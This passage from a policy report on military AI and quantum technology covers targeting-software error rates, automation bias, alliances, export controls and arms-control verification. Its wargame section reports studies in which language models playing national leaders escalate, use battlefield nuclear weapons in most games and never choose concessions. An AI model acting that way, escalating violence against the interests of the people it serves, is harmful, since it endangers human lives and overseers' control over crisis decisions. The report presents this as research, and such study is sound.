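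Whether this works depends on how often the software and the staff miss the same mistakes. Suppose a list contains ten mistaken targets, and software catches 80 per cent of them, rested staff also catch 80 per cent, and tired staff catch half.

| Who checks the list | Mistaken targets that get through |
|---|---|
| Rested staff alone | 2 |
| Tired staff alone | 5 |
| Software, then tired staff checking independently | 1 |
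| Software, with staff approving whatever it passes | 2 |
| Software, then tired staff, when five mistakes come from an outdated record that both trust | 5.5 |

Even staff who simply approve the software's choices do better here than tired staff alone. But an outdated record can get past both checks, because neither has anything to compare it with. The gain also disappears if the force uses the time saved to strike more targets. With ten times as many targets, two mistakes would become 20, compared with the original five.

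Real software may not catch 80 per cent. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. The software has probably improved since, but recognising a truck is a different task from finding out whether a building is still a barracks.

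Staff who think the software is good may check less carefully. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence points against it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI or a human. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much, while those who knew more were better at judging when to rely on it. The participants were members of the public, not trained analysts, but the result suggests that a short introductory course could make the problem worse.

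The most useful software for preventing another Minab would therefore look for reasons not to strike, using sources the original analyst did not have. Palantir's new tools seem to be a step toward this. The Pentagon could measure their value by counting how many known mistakes they find in old target files, with and without staff.

### Language models as leaders in a crisis

Researchers have also tested what language models do when they make the decisions themselves. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had copies of the same model run eight imaginary countries. In each of 14 turns, a country could choose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from diplomatic visits to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, Claude 2 and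 Llama 2. Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios, which started in peace, with an invasion or with a cyberattack.

All five models escalated at times, often suddenly, and tended to build up their forces even when the game began peacefully. GPT-3.5's average score on the researchers' escalation scale rose from about 10 to 26 in the peaceful scenario. Nuclear attacks were rare, but the version of GPT-4 without safety training, which was the least predictable model, once justified using nuclear weapons with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

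Those models are now obsolete. Kenneth Payne of King's College London used much stronger ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026): GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It had about 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

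At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). About three-quarters of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack, meaning attacks on an enemy's cities and homeland. All-out nuclear war was rare, and some cases resulted from a rule that imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a model's choice with a more violent one. No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply.

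In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was restrained and never won. When the game had a known final turn, it became far more aggressive and won three-quarters of the time. This doesn't show that haste causes escalation, because the model had just as much time to think. Anything it failed to gain by the last turn was lost, so its position was more like that of a government that expects its chance to disappear than that of a tired officer with a minute to decide.

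### Why the games may not predict real use

Nobody has shown that any government lets a language model decide whether to start or escalate a war. In Maven, the model helps staff analyse intelligence and plan. A model's tendency to choose nuclear weapons in a game may not affect how well it summarises a report.

The games also leave out much of what restrains leaders. Nobody dies, no allies object and no generals refuse an order. The list of actions includes nuclear weapons on every turn, and the rules reward gaining territory. A model may also identify the situation as a game and act as a player would. Small changes in the rules can greatly affect the results, as the deadline did with GPT-5.2.

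Payne's 21 games lack a comparison with people playing under the same rules, which is a bigger problem than the small number of games. If the games were independent, the observed nuclear-use rate of 95 per cent would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 76 to nearly 100 per cent, and even the low end of that range is alarming.

Max Lamparth and colleagues made that kind of comparison with older models in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts, working in teams, and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The models and the experts broadly agreed on many decisions but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models differed from one another. Telling a model that its simulated players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths should have mattered a great deal, but it made little difference.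 This is reason to doubt that these models can stand in for real leaders, even when their average choices look sensible.

Language models could still influence a crisis by drafting the options that leaders see. If a model's list left out every concession, as the choices in Payne's games did, a leader with little time might not think to ask for one. Armed forces could test for this by giving models and experienced staff the same crises and comparing the options they list.

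Automated systems on opposing sides could also react to each other before anyone could intervene. Scharre compares this danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down about 9 per cent and most of the way back up within an hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading for everyone when this happens, but rival armed forces have no authority above them that can halt both sides.

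On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had only a few minutes to judge whether the warning was real. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and no ground radar confirmed the warning, so he told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

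## Do alliances slow the race or speed it up?

Allies can share the work of testing a new weapon and warn each other about its faults. They also have to fight together, so the slower members come under pressure to adopt whatever the fastest one uses. NATO and AUKUS, the pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, show both effects.

### More time or a faster tempo

Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China in some military use of AI, and Britain and Japan have skills that would add three months to that lead. If the three allies pooled their work, they could spend the extra three months on testing and still be six months ahead.

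Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the same conclusion if all the competitors know each other's capabilities, because a bigger lead lets the leader take more precautions. At the highest level of enmity, a lead of 0.3 gives a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If the leader extends its lead to 0.45 by pooling capabilities with partners, the risk falls to 55 per cent. But if the rival also finds partners and cuts the lead back to 0.3, the risk returns to 70 per cent.

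Allies also have good reason to check each other's weapons, because one ally's weapons may hit another's forces by mistake. In 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado.

Allies feel pressure to keep pace because they have to share information in battle. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, many allied aircraft lacked secure radios that worked with American ones, so crews sometimes had to use open channels the enemy could hear. AI could create a similar gap in how fast allies make decisions. If American staff approve targets in minutes and a German headquarters needs hours, the Germans must hurry, leave the decision to the Americans or stay out of the strikes.

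Allies can also slow a war by objecting. During NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, several governments reviewed sensitive targets, and France held up strikes on bridges in Belgrade. Many American officers disliked this "war by committee". When the United States attacked Afghanistan two years later, it declined most of what NATO offered and chose its partners one by one.

Allies can slow the leading country only when it needs them. Even in NATO's Kosovo campaign, American stealth bombers flew under separate American orders, and one of them hit the Chinese embassy. Allied officers had little chance to catch that mistake, though they might have missed it too.

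### NATO's AI principles and its Maven system

NATO's first AI strategy, from October 2021, is good evidence that safeguards can spread through an alliance. It has six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The list closely follows the five principles the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, so 30 countries agreed to something like American policy within two years.

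NATO set up a Data and AI Review Board in 2022 to turn the principles into a certification standard. It also called for a shared network of AI testing facilities in its revised strategy of July 2024. But each member applies the principles through its own laws and procedures, and the Pentagon hasn't finished much of the work on its own version.

In March 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters near Mons in Belgium that would run a war. The purchase took six months from stating the requirement to acquiring the system, and officials called it one of the fastest in NATO's history. They planned to start using the system within 30 days and announced no test results.

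Buying Maven in six months wasn't reckless, since American forces had already used the software for years. But the Pentagon's own figures showed that its image recognition did badly in poor visibility, which is common in a Baltic winter. The purchase also brings American targeting methods into the headquarters where allied officers plan together, which makes it harder for any of them to work at a slower pace.

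Sharing software can spread corrections among allies as well as hasten adoption. After the Minab strike, Palantir built tools to find inconsistent intelligence. If it gives them to NATO, every ally using the system will get a check that few would have built alone. But a fault in the shared software would also reach all of them. France has paid for its own system, ARTEMIS.IA, partly to avoid depending on an American supplier.

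### NATO's quantum plans

In its quantum strategy, approved in 2023, NATO told allies to "urgently accelerate" the development of quantum technologies and take a "learn-by-doing" approach to using them. The public summary has a short passage on responsible innovation, covering data privacy, future international norms and sustainability. The summary doesn't discuss how a rival might react if it feared that quantum technologies could expose its submarines or break its codes.

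On 30 July 2026, the allies approved a roadmap for carrying out the strategy, and NATO (2026) released a summary on 29 September. One project is a quantum-resistant link between NATO's Brussels headquarters and Mons, due in the last quarter of 2027 (Eurasia Review, *NATO’s Quantum Deadline Starts Before Q-Day*). Another, QUESTOR, will test quantum sensors at sea without satellite navigation. NATO also plans its first criteria for assessing quantum technology by the second quarter of 2027 (Eurasia Review, *After Shenzhen, Quantum Sensors Could Change Who Can Navigate*). If the allies accept common criteria, a trial in one country can count in another, which would save time without skipping a test.

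NATO has not moved quickly on quantum technology so far. Its Brussels–Mons pilot costs €8 million, according to Ivezic (2026), in *NATO Quantum Roadmap and the Missing PQC Migration Date*. The Transatlantic Quantum Community, which supports NATO's quantum roadmap, now includes 24 of the alliance's 32 members and six partner countries, but it is informal and its advice is not binding, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO unveils quantum roadmap reshaping defence with AI, space breakthroughs*. Faster adoption is one of the group's priorities. Its industry network has more than 240 members, according to The Brussels Times' *Netherlands steps ahead as NATO quantum chair amid defence tech push*.

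This slowness is dangerous in encryption. NATO promises in the strategy to move its own systems to quantum-safe cryptography, but Ivezic points out that the roadmap has no completion date. National deadlines run from 2030 to 2035, so the slowest ally could expose shared secrets. Eurasia Review adds that an old system or a contractor can also expose them, even after the main network has switched.

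The problem grows with the number of members. If each of the 32 allies had a 95 per cent chance of finishing on time, independently of the others, there would be only a 19 per cent chance that all of them did. For the three members of AUKUS, it would be 86 per cent. Not every secret goes to all 32 members, so NATO could protect the most sensitive ones by sharing them only with allies that have finished. In this case, a fast member that sets the pace for the others makes everyone safer.

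### What AUKUS has produced

Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021. Its first pillar is a plan to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. The second covers shared technology, including AI, quantum devices, undersea systems, cyber operations and hypersonic missiles.

By the end of 2025 the second pillar had produced many trials but hardly any equipment in regular service. At Upavon in England in April 2023, the partners flew and drove a joint swarm of drones, exchanged AI models and retrained some of them during flight. Later that year, in South Australia, they tested whether robotic vehicles could keep working under jamming and other electronic attacks.

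The AI project closest to service is software that lets P-8A patrol aircraft from all three countries analyse data from each other's sonobuoys, floating devices that listen for submarines. Ministers announced it in December 2023 and still described it as work in progress a year later. In 2022, the partners planned to spend three years testing quantum navigation and timing devices, but none of them had announced a system in service when the three years ended.

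This is a poor record for a pact meant to field technology quickly, but a better one if the pact is judged on shared testing. A model gets a harder test when another country's engineers try to make it fail than when only its developers check it.

American export law causes part of the delay. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations can require a licence for sharing parts, software or even technical advice with a foreigner. An exemption for Australia and Britain took effect in September 2024. Australia's government says the exemption removes the licence requirement for more than 70 per cent of the American defence exports to Australia that fall under these rules. Some technologies are still excluded, and critics say the list includes some of what the second pillar is supposed to develop.

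Classification is a separate barrier. American officials can't show documents marked "NOFORN" to any foreign national, even one from a close ally. A British tester may therefore see that a system fails without getting the design details or training data that would explain why.

### The case that nobody can build quantum technology alone

*The Quantum Revolution* (2026) is a guide for allied governments by Eyck Freymann and three co-authors at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. It describes at least three quantum races with different suppliers and timetables, and rejects the idea of a two-country race. Like Federici, it puts the United States ahead in computing and China ahead in communication, but it treats sensing as an open contest among the United States, Europe and China.

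Their main argument is that quantum hardware depends on parts from several countries. Some of the best dilution refrigerators, which cool many quantum computers, come from Finland. Dutch and Swiss firms make control equipment and detectors that register single particles of light. Japan supplies much of the optics and many of the lasers. Often only one company has the skill to make a given part.

Such a company can give a small country great power over an industry. The authors cite ASML, the Dutch firm whose machines print the most advanced computer chips. They expect similar chokepoints in quantum technology, perhaps in refrigeration, detectors or error-correction software, and warn that China would need to capture only one of them to cause serious trouble. They therefore want allies to map and protect the supply chain now, before one type of hardware dominates.

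They also doubt that the market will pay for quantum computers. They see only code-breaking and simulation as clear uses, and only governments as plausible legitimate customers for code-breaking. A company could therefore build a working machine and still go bankrupt. They argue that allied governments should jointly support these companies in return for early access to the machines.

They also don't think the United States could keep a breakthrough to itself. The research community is small and international, so a discovery at Stanford or Cambridge would be "global knowledge within months". They conclude that the task is to "orchestrate an alliance" in which the United States provides software and assembles complete systems, Europe and Japan make the critical hardware, and Britain, the EU and Australia lead much of the work on sensing.

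The argument about parts is convincing, although the dependence is mutual. In 2023 Bluefors, the Finnish refrigerator maker, bought an American company that makes the coolers for the first stage of cooling. The refrigerators also need helium-3, a rare gas that comes mostly from the decay of tritium held for nuclear weapons, so the United States and Russia are major sources. A country that cut off its allies could soon run short of parts or materials.

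The claim that breakthroughs spread fast fits less easily with the same guide's claim that the first to field jam-resistant quantum navigation "will build wide moats". Both can be true if ideas spread quickly but manufacturing capacity does not. But the guide bases the second claim on semiconductors, where early leads grew as demand grew, and armed forces buy far fewer navigation sensors than people buy chips.

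Governments have begun some of the coordination the guide recommends. Members of the Quantum Development Group, a forum of friendly countries, met in London in April 2026 and agreed that it was important to work more closely with industry, investors and researchers, according to Britain's science department, DSIT (2026). That falls far short of an agreement on which country will make components such as lasers.

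### Export controls among friends

Controlling a chokepoint works only if every country that holds part of it acts at about the same time. The United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, but Dutch restrictions on some of ASML's machines took full effect only in January 2024. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023, partly because Chinese buyers were stocking up.

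Allies coordinated better on quantum technology. The usual forum for export controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus and includes Russia. Britain, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Canada therefore put almost identical export limits into their own rules, and the United States followed in September 2024. The American rule lets exporters ship to countries with matching controls without a separate licence for each sale. The EU added quantum computers and their cooling equipment to its common control list in 2025.

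The limits depend on both the number of qubits and their error rate. Under the 2024 American rule, a computer with 34 to 99 qubits needs a licence only if no more than one in 10,000 of its basic two-qubit operations goes wrong. A computer with at least 2,000 qubits needs one whatever its error rate. Quantinuum's Helios, with 98 qubits and about eight errors in 10,000 operations, would fall just outside the first threshold, so governments will have to keep revising the numbers as designs change.

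Controls on cooling equipment are easier to justify if knowledge spreads in months, because publishing research doesn't transfer the hardware. But they also encourage China to build its own hardware, and Chinese firms including Origin Quantum have announced dilution refrigerators. Outsiders have little independent evidence of how well these refrigerators perform.

The US government has sometimes treated allies as a risk in AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 partners almost unrestricted access to advanced chips but capped sales to most other countries, including NATO members such as Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Allies can't easily build a shared lead in AI if some of them don't know whether they will be able to buy the chips.

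### European independence

In March 2025, Washington stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, which showed Europeans how harmful dependence on the United States can be. On 25 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Quantum Act and a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund. Its announcement, *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*, describes the Act as a way to turn research into products, strengthen supply chains and prepare for post-quantum cryptography.

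Under the proposal, public bodies could buy quantum technology only from companies under EU control or from approved foreign partners. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?* that the rule extends to subcontractors. The test is who has decisive influence over the company, not whether it has a factory in Europe, so the European subsidiaries of IBM, Google and Microsoft could lose access to some contracts, according to El Español's *Quantum Act* (2026). So could European start-ups that have sold control to foreign investors.

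American buyers have already given Europe cause for concern. In 2025 the US company IonQ took control of ID Quantique, a Swiss maker of detectors and quantum communication equipment, and bought Oxford Ionics, a British quantum computer company, for about $1.1 billion. The Hoover paper places the hardware chokepoints in Europe and Japan, but control of a chokepoint can pass to another country when a foreign company buys the supplier.

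Kitson's *EU plans to set up €50bn fund to support European tech companies* (2026) reports that the proposed fund is meant to keep such companies based in Europe. The fund is needed, since European quantum start-ups raised €1.1 billion in 2025 and American ones raised about €7 billion. The European Parliament's briefing *Quantum act* (2026), written before the proposal, also identified private investment as the key. But the €50 billion is a target, and TelecomTV's *EC preps €50bn sovereign tech equity fund* notes that the Commission has allocated no budget for the fund, which it hopes to open by 2028. The Parliament and the member governments have yet to agree to the Act.

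According to El Español, the Commission lists Europe's dependence on outsiders for lasers, detectors and refrigeration as a weakness. This complicates the Hoover argument, because the Hoover guide describes Europe as strong in those same parts. Both accounts could be true, since Europe can have the best firm for one type of laser and import several others, and the guide counts Switzerland as part of Europe although it isn't in the EU. The Commission wants commercially viable European production of certain critical components by 2032 or 2033. Some duplication would help the whole alliance, because a second supplier protects every member if a fire or a hostile takeover removes the first.

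Duplicating whole quantum computers is harder to justify. The European Commission wants machines with about 100 logical qubits by around 2030, and the US Department of Energy wants roughly the same size by 2028. The German Marshall Fund (2026) finds that the United States, Europe and Japan each want to lead in quantum technology and use technical standards to extend their influence. This rivalry spreads scarce engineers across competing programmes, though it doesn't make a quantum computer more dangerous.

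The openness of the European market depends on the exceptions for foreign companies. The Commission could admit companies from countries that give European firms similar access, and The Brussels Times' *EU Quantum Act to target encryption, supply chains, and new investment push* reports that the Commission plans to work with international partners on shared security interests. Britain and Switzerland would need reciprocal access agreements as much as the United States would.

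Independence could also protect safeguards in military AI. A European ministry that can buy only American models may have to accept whatever limits the Pentagon has left in place. It could insist on stricter limits if it had its own supplier, though it might also use that supplier to move faster.

### China, Russia, Iran and North Korea

The four main American adversaries exchange weapons, parts and battlefield lessons, mostly because of Russia's war in Ukraine.

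| From | To | Main help |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Russia | Shahed drones, then designs and help for a factory in Tatarstan |
| North Korea | Russia | Shells, ballistic missiles and more than 10,000 troops |
| Russia | North Korea | Air-defence equipment and help with drones |
| China | Russia | Machine tools and electronics |

An ally's help can improve a weapon quickly. Ukrainian military sources told Reuters in February 2025 that North Korean ballistic missiles were landing within 50 to 100 metres of their targets, after earlier missing by one to three kilometres. The sources couldn't tell whether better guidance or better targeting data explained the change. Either way, North Korea learned how its missiles performed in combat.

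China's contribution is the largest, although Beijing denies supplying weapons to either side. American officials estimated that about 90 per cent of Russia's imported microelectronics came from China in 2023. China has also shared some newer technology. Scientists from the two countries used the Micius satellite to send quantum keys between ground stations near Moscow and Urumqi, 3,800 kilometres apart. In January 2025 Putin published an order for his government and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, to cooperate with China on AI.

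China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have no common treaty or joint command. North Korea has a 1961 mutual defence treaty with China and a 2024 one with Russia. Russia's 2025 treaty with Iran does not commit either country to defend the other, and when Israel and the United States bombed Iran that June, none of the other three joined the fighting. China and Russia also deal with the United States without Iran and North Korea, as they did at a three-way summit in Shenzhen in November 2026.

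China and Russia don't fully trust each other. In June 2025 The New York Times reported on an internal document in which Russia's security service called China "the enemy" and warned that Chinese spies were after Russian military technology. China has much to lose by giving its best AI or quantum research to a partner that might leak it, and Russia has little to offer in return except combat experience and older military technology.

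The network therefore does more to help its members copy drones and missiles than to help any of them build a better AI model or quantum computer. It gives them little of the extra testing time that a pooled lead could provide, and no public evidence suggests that they share safety rules. Western planners who treat the four as one bloc will overestimate what each can do and may hurry more than they need to. Drones are a concern even without a formal alliance, since Chinese companies will sell Russia the parts anyway.

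## Could rivals agree to hold back?

In February 1922, about fifteen years after HMS Dreadnought entered service, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty limiting their battleships. All five wanted to save money. They could agree on specific limits because a ship's weight and the size of its guns can be measured. They could also expect to catch anyone building extra battleships, since each one took years to build in a shipyard that outsiders could watch. Excess weight was easier to hide. When the Italian cruiser Gorizia docked at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British found that it was well over the treaty's 10,000-ton limit for cruisers.

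An agreement to hold back on military AI or quantum technology would need a shared interest, a limit that both sides can define, and a way to detect breaches.

| What an agreement would limit | Shared interest | A line both sides can define | Detecting a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | Strong | Clear for the order to launch, vague for the advice behind it | Almost impossible, but cheating gains little |
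| Autonomous weapons | Weak among the major powers | Disputed | Hard, because the difference may be only software |
| Training of frontier models | Disputed | Possible, as an amount of computing | Possible at large data centres, harder at small ones |
| Code-breaking quantum computers | Very weak | Possible on paper | Hard to find the machine, almost impossible to see it used |

### Human control of nuclear weapons

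Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that China's official summary included the same point, and that it was unclear whether further talks would follow.

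The agreement has no inspections, but it may not need them. A leader has little to gain by giving the launch decision to a computer that could make the kind of mistake Soviet warning satellites made in 1983. The exception is a government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that case in the 1980s. If it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with Moscow, a few officers in a bunker could launch the remaining missiles. The officers still made the final decision, but fear of a first strike had led the Soviet Union to automate most of the steps before it.

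The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still report an attack, estimate its size and draft the president's options, and a mistake at any of those points could lead a human to give the wrong order. In 2022 the United States promised, on its own, to keep a human involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. A joint promise that broad would be more useful but impossible to check. No country would let a rival examine its nuclear command software, because the inspectors might learn how to disable it.

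On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and that Putin said nobody would have to comply. China has consistently refused to join talks with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

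The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, claimed a bigger result the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes the agreement in two ways. One is that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would rule out every autonomous weapon. The other is that no "major military operation" should start without a human, which would rule out hardly any, since a single drone choosing and attacking a truck isn't a major operation. The second reading is easier to reconcile with the Pentagon's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command. China's foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism agreed by the two leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

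### Autonomous weapons and the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with rules on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. At the December 2021 review conference, most members wanted to negotiate binding limits. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel stopped them. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead. China supported a ban on using such weapons but not on developing them, which would let it stockpile them until a war began.

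The next review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some delegations wouldn't accept the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. A group of government experts has two years to develop it and recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

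Both reactions are fair. The experts already have agreed elements to work from, but the opponents joined the process without accepting that it should lead to legal rules.

Supporters could also write a treaty without the major powers. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiations. At least 35 of them must be outside the 1980 convention, which has only 128 members. Campaigners point to the 1997 landmine treaty, which other governments negotiated this way. It greatly reduced the use of mines even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left that treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. They would be under pressure to leave a treaty on autonomous weapons too if Russia stayed out.

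States also find it difficult to agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. A broad definition would cover weapons already in service, such as Israel's Harpy, while China's narrow one would cover almost nothing. The Red Cross suggests banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restricting the others. A ban on targeting people is clearer than a rule about how much control a human must have, but it would not cover a weapon aimed at trucks, which also kills their drivers.

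Breaches would be hard to prove. A drone that waits for a pilot's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can quickly remove the need for approval. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which can attack without a link to an operator. Nobody has publicly established whether they attacked that way in Libya. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that public information often doesn't show how far humans took part in an attack.

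Records could help a little. A force could log who approved each strike and when, and show the log to investigators after a disputed attack. It could also publish a "hash" of the software it had tested, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone alters it. A hash doesn't reveal how the software works, but anyone who recovered the software from a captured drone could check whether it was the tested version. A match would prove only that nobody had changed the software since the test, not that it was safe. Armies that update their drones every few weeks would also have to keep publishing new hashes.

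Voluntary pledges have lost support as they have become more specific. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a general "blueprint for action" at a 2024 summit on responsible military AI in Seoul. According to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, signed a list of 20 principles on 5 February 2026. The principles include human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. Neither the United States nor China signed. Delegates said that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

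Ukraine signed, although it is at war and depends on drones. This suggests that the principles don't hinder a military much in combat, perhaps because they aren't binding.

### Limiting the training of AI models

A limit on training frontier models would be easier to define because training uses a measurable amount of computing. The European Union already imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

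Large training runs are also hard to hide. Suppose a banned run would take 100,000 advanced chips five months. The chips and their cooling might draw about 140 megawatts, and satellite images can show the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment this requires. A country that hid only 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building would need about 42 years for the same run.

That protection weakens as methods improve. If the computing needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, after four years the 1,000 hidden chips could finish the run in about six months. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites. A country may also have more hidden chips than its rival thinks. If smugglers brought $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia, as Epoch AI thinks possible, that would be about 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, enough for the whole run in this example.

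Satellites can't show what a data centre is computing, because one that trains a new model looks much like one that runs a chatbot for millions of people. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to check:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a hash of the part of the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run that is detailed enough for someone to repeat parts of it.
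3. Inspectors read the hashes on a random sample of chips and repeat short sections of the run to see whether the results match.
4. Governments track sales of advanced chips, so that nobody can build up a large undeclared stock.

Sampling makes inspection practical. If a country used 1 per cent of its declared chips for a banned run, inspectors who checked 300 declared chips at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that was used in the run. But the sample would not include any chips the country had not declared.

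Records of safety tests could help show what a model can do, which the amount of computing doesn't reveal. But a developer might test carelessly or leave out bad results, so inspectors would learn more by running their own tests on the model.

The bigger obstacle is that Washington doesn't want a limit. In September 2026 Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, while independent estimates are closer to six or seven months. In Shenzhen he opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

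At the same meeting, Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. His government wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Global limits would suit the country that is behind, because they would slow the leader more. Xi may also be sincerely worried about the technology, but an American president can't easily tell whether he is.

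### Code-breaking computers

A code-breaking quantum computer would be much harder to limit. Each government would like one, and a country that could read its rival's messages would try to keep that secret. Negotiators could set a limit based on the number of qubits and their error rate, as export controls already do. But a big enough machine built for chemistry could also break codes just by running a different program.

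Decrypting recorded messages leaves no trace on the victim's network, so the victim couldn't detect it. The quantum computer might not stand out either, since a design with 26,000 atoms could probably fit in an ordinary laboratory building. A mathematical breakthrough in code-breaking might need no special equipment, and intelligence agencies can keep such discoveries secret for decades. British government mathematicians invented public-key encryption in the early 1970s, but Britain didn't admit it until 1997.

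Outsiders could look for indirect signs, such as unusual purchases of refrigerators, lasers or helium-3, or leading scientists who stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals, concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Such signs can start a race as easily as they can verify an agreement, because they show that a rival is hiding something but not how far it has got.

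A rule against forging digital signatures would be easier to check than a ban on the quantum computers that could forge them, because a forged software update leaves evidence, but someone would still have to act on that evidence. In 2015 the United States, China and Russia accepted a voluntary UN norm against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure. That December, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and Western governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. Replacing old encryption protects a country better than such a promise and doesn't require anyone else's agreement.

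### The case against an agreement

Sceptics think a cheater would win. Suppose a country gains *G* if it breaks an agreement unnoticed and loses *L* if its rival catches it, and the chance of being caught is *d*. On average, cheating pays unless

*d* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If the gain is a quarter of the loss, the agreement needs a 20 per cent chance of catching a cheat. If the gain is nine times the loss, it needs a 90 per cent chance. People who believe that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world think *G* is enormous, so almost no inspection system would satisfy them.

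The other country also has to detect cheating early. If a banned model takes five months to train and inspectors notice after two, that country has three months to respond before the model is finished, but if they notice only after training ends, the cheater already has it.

The sceptics' best example is the 1972 convention that banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme to tens of thousands of staff. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Missiles are much easier to count than AI models, yet New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor (Gulf News, *'No winners in nuclear war'*).

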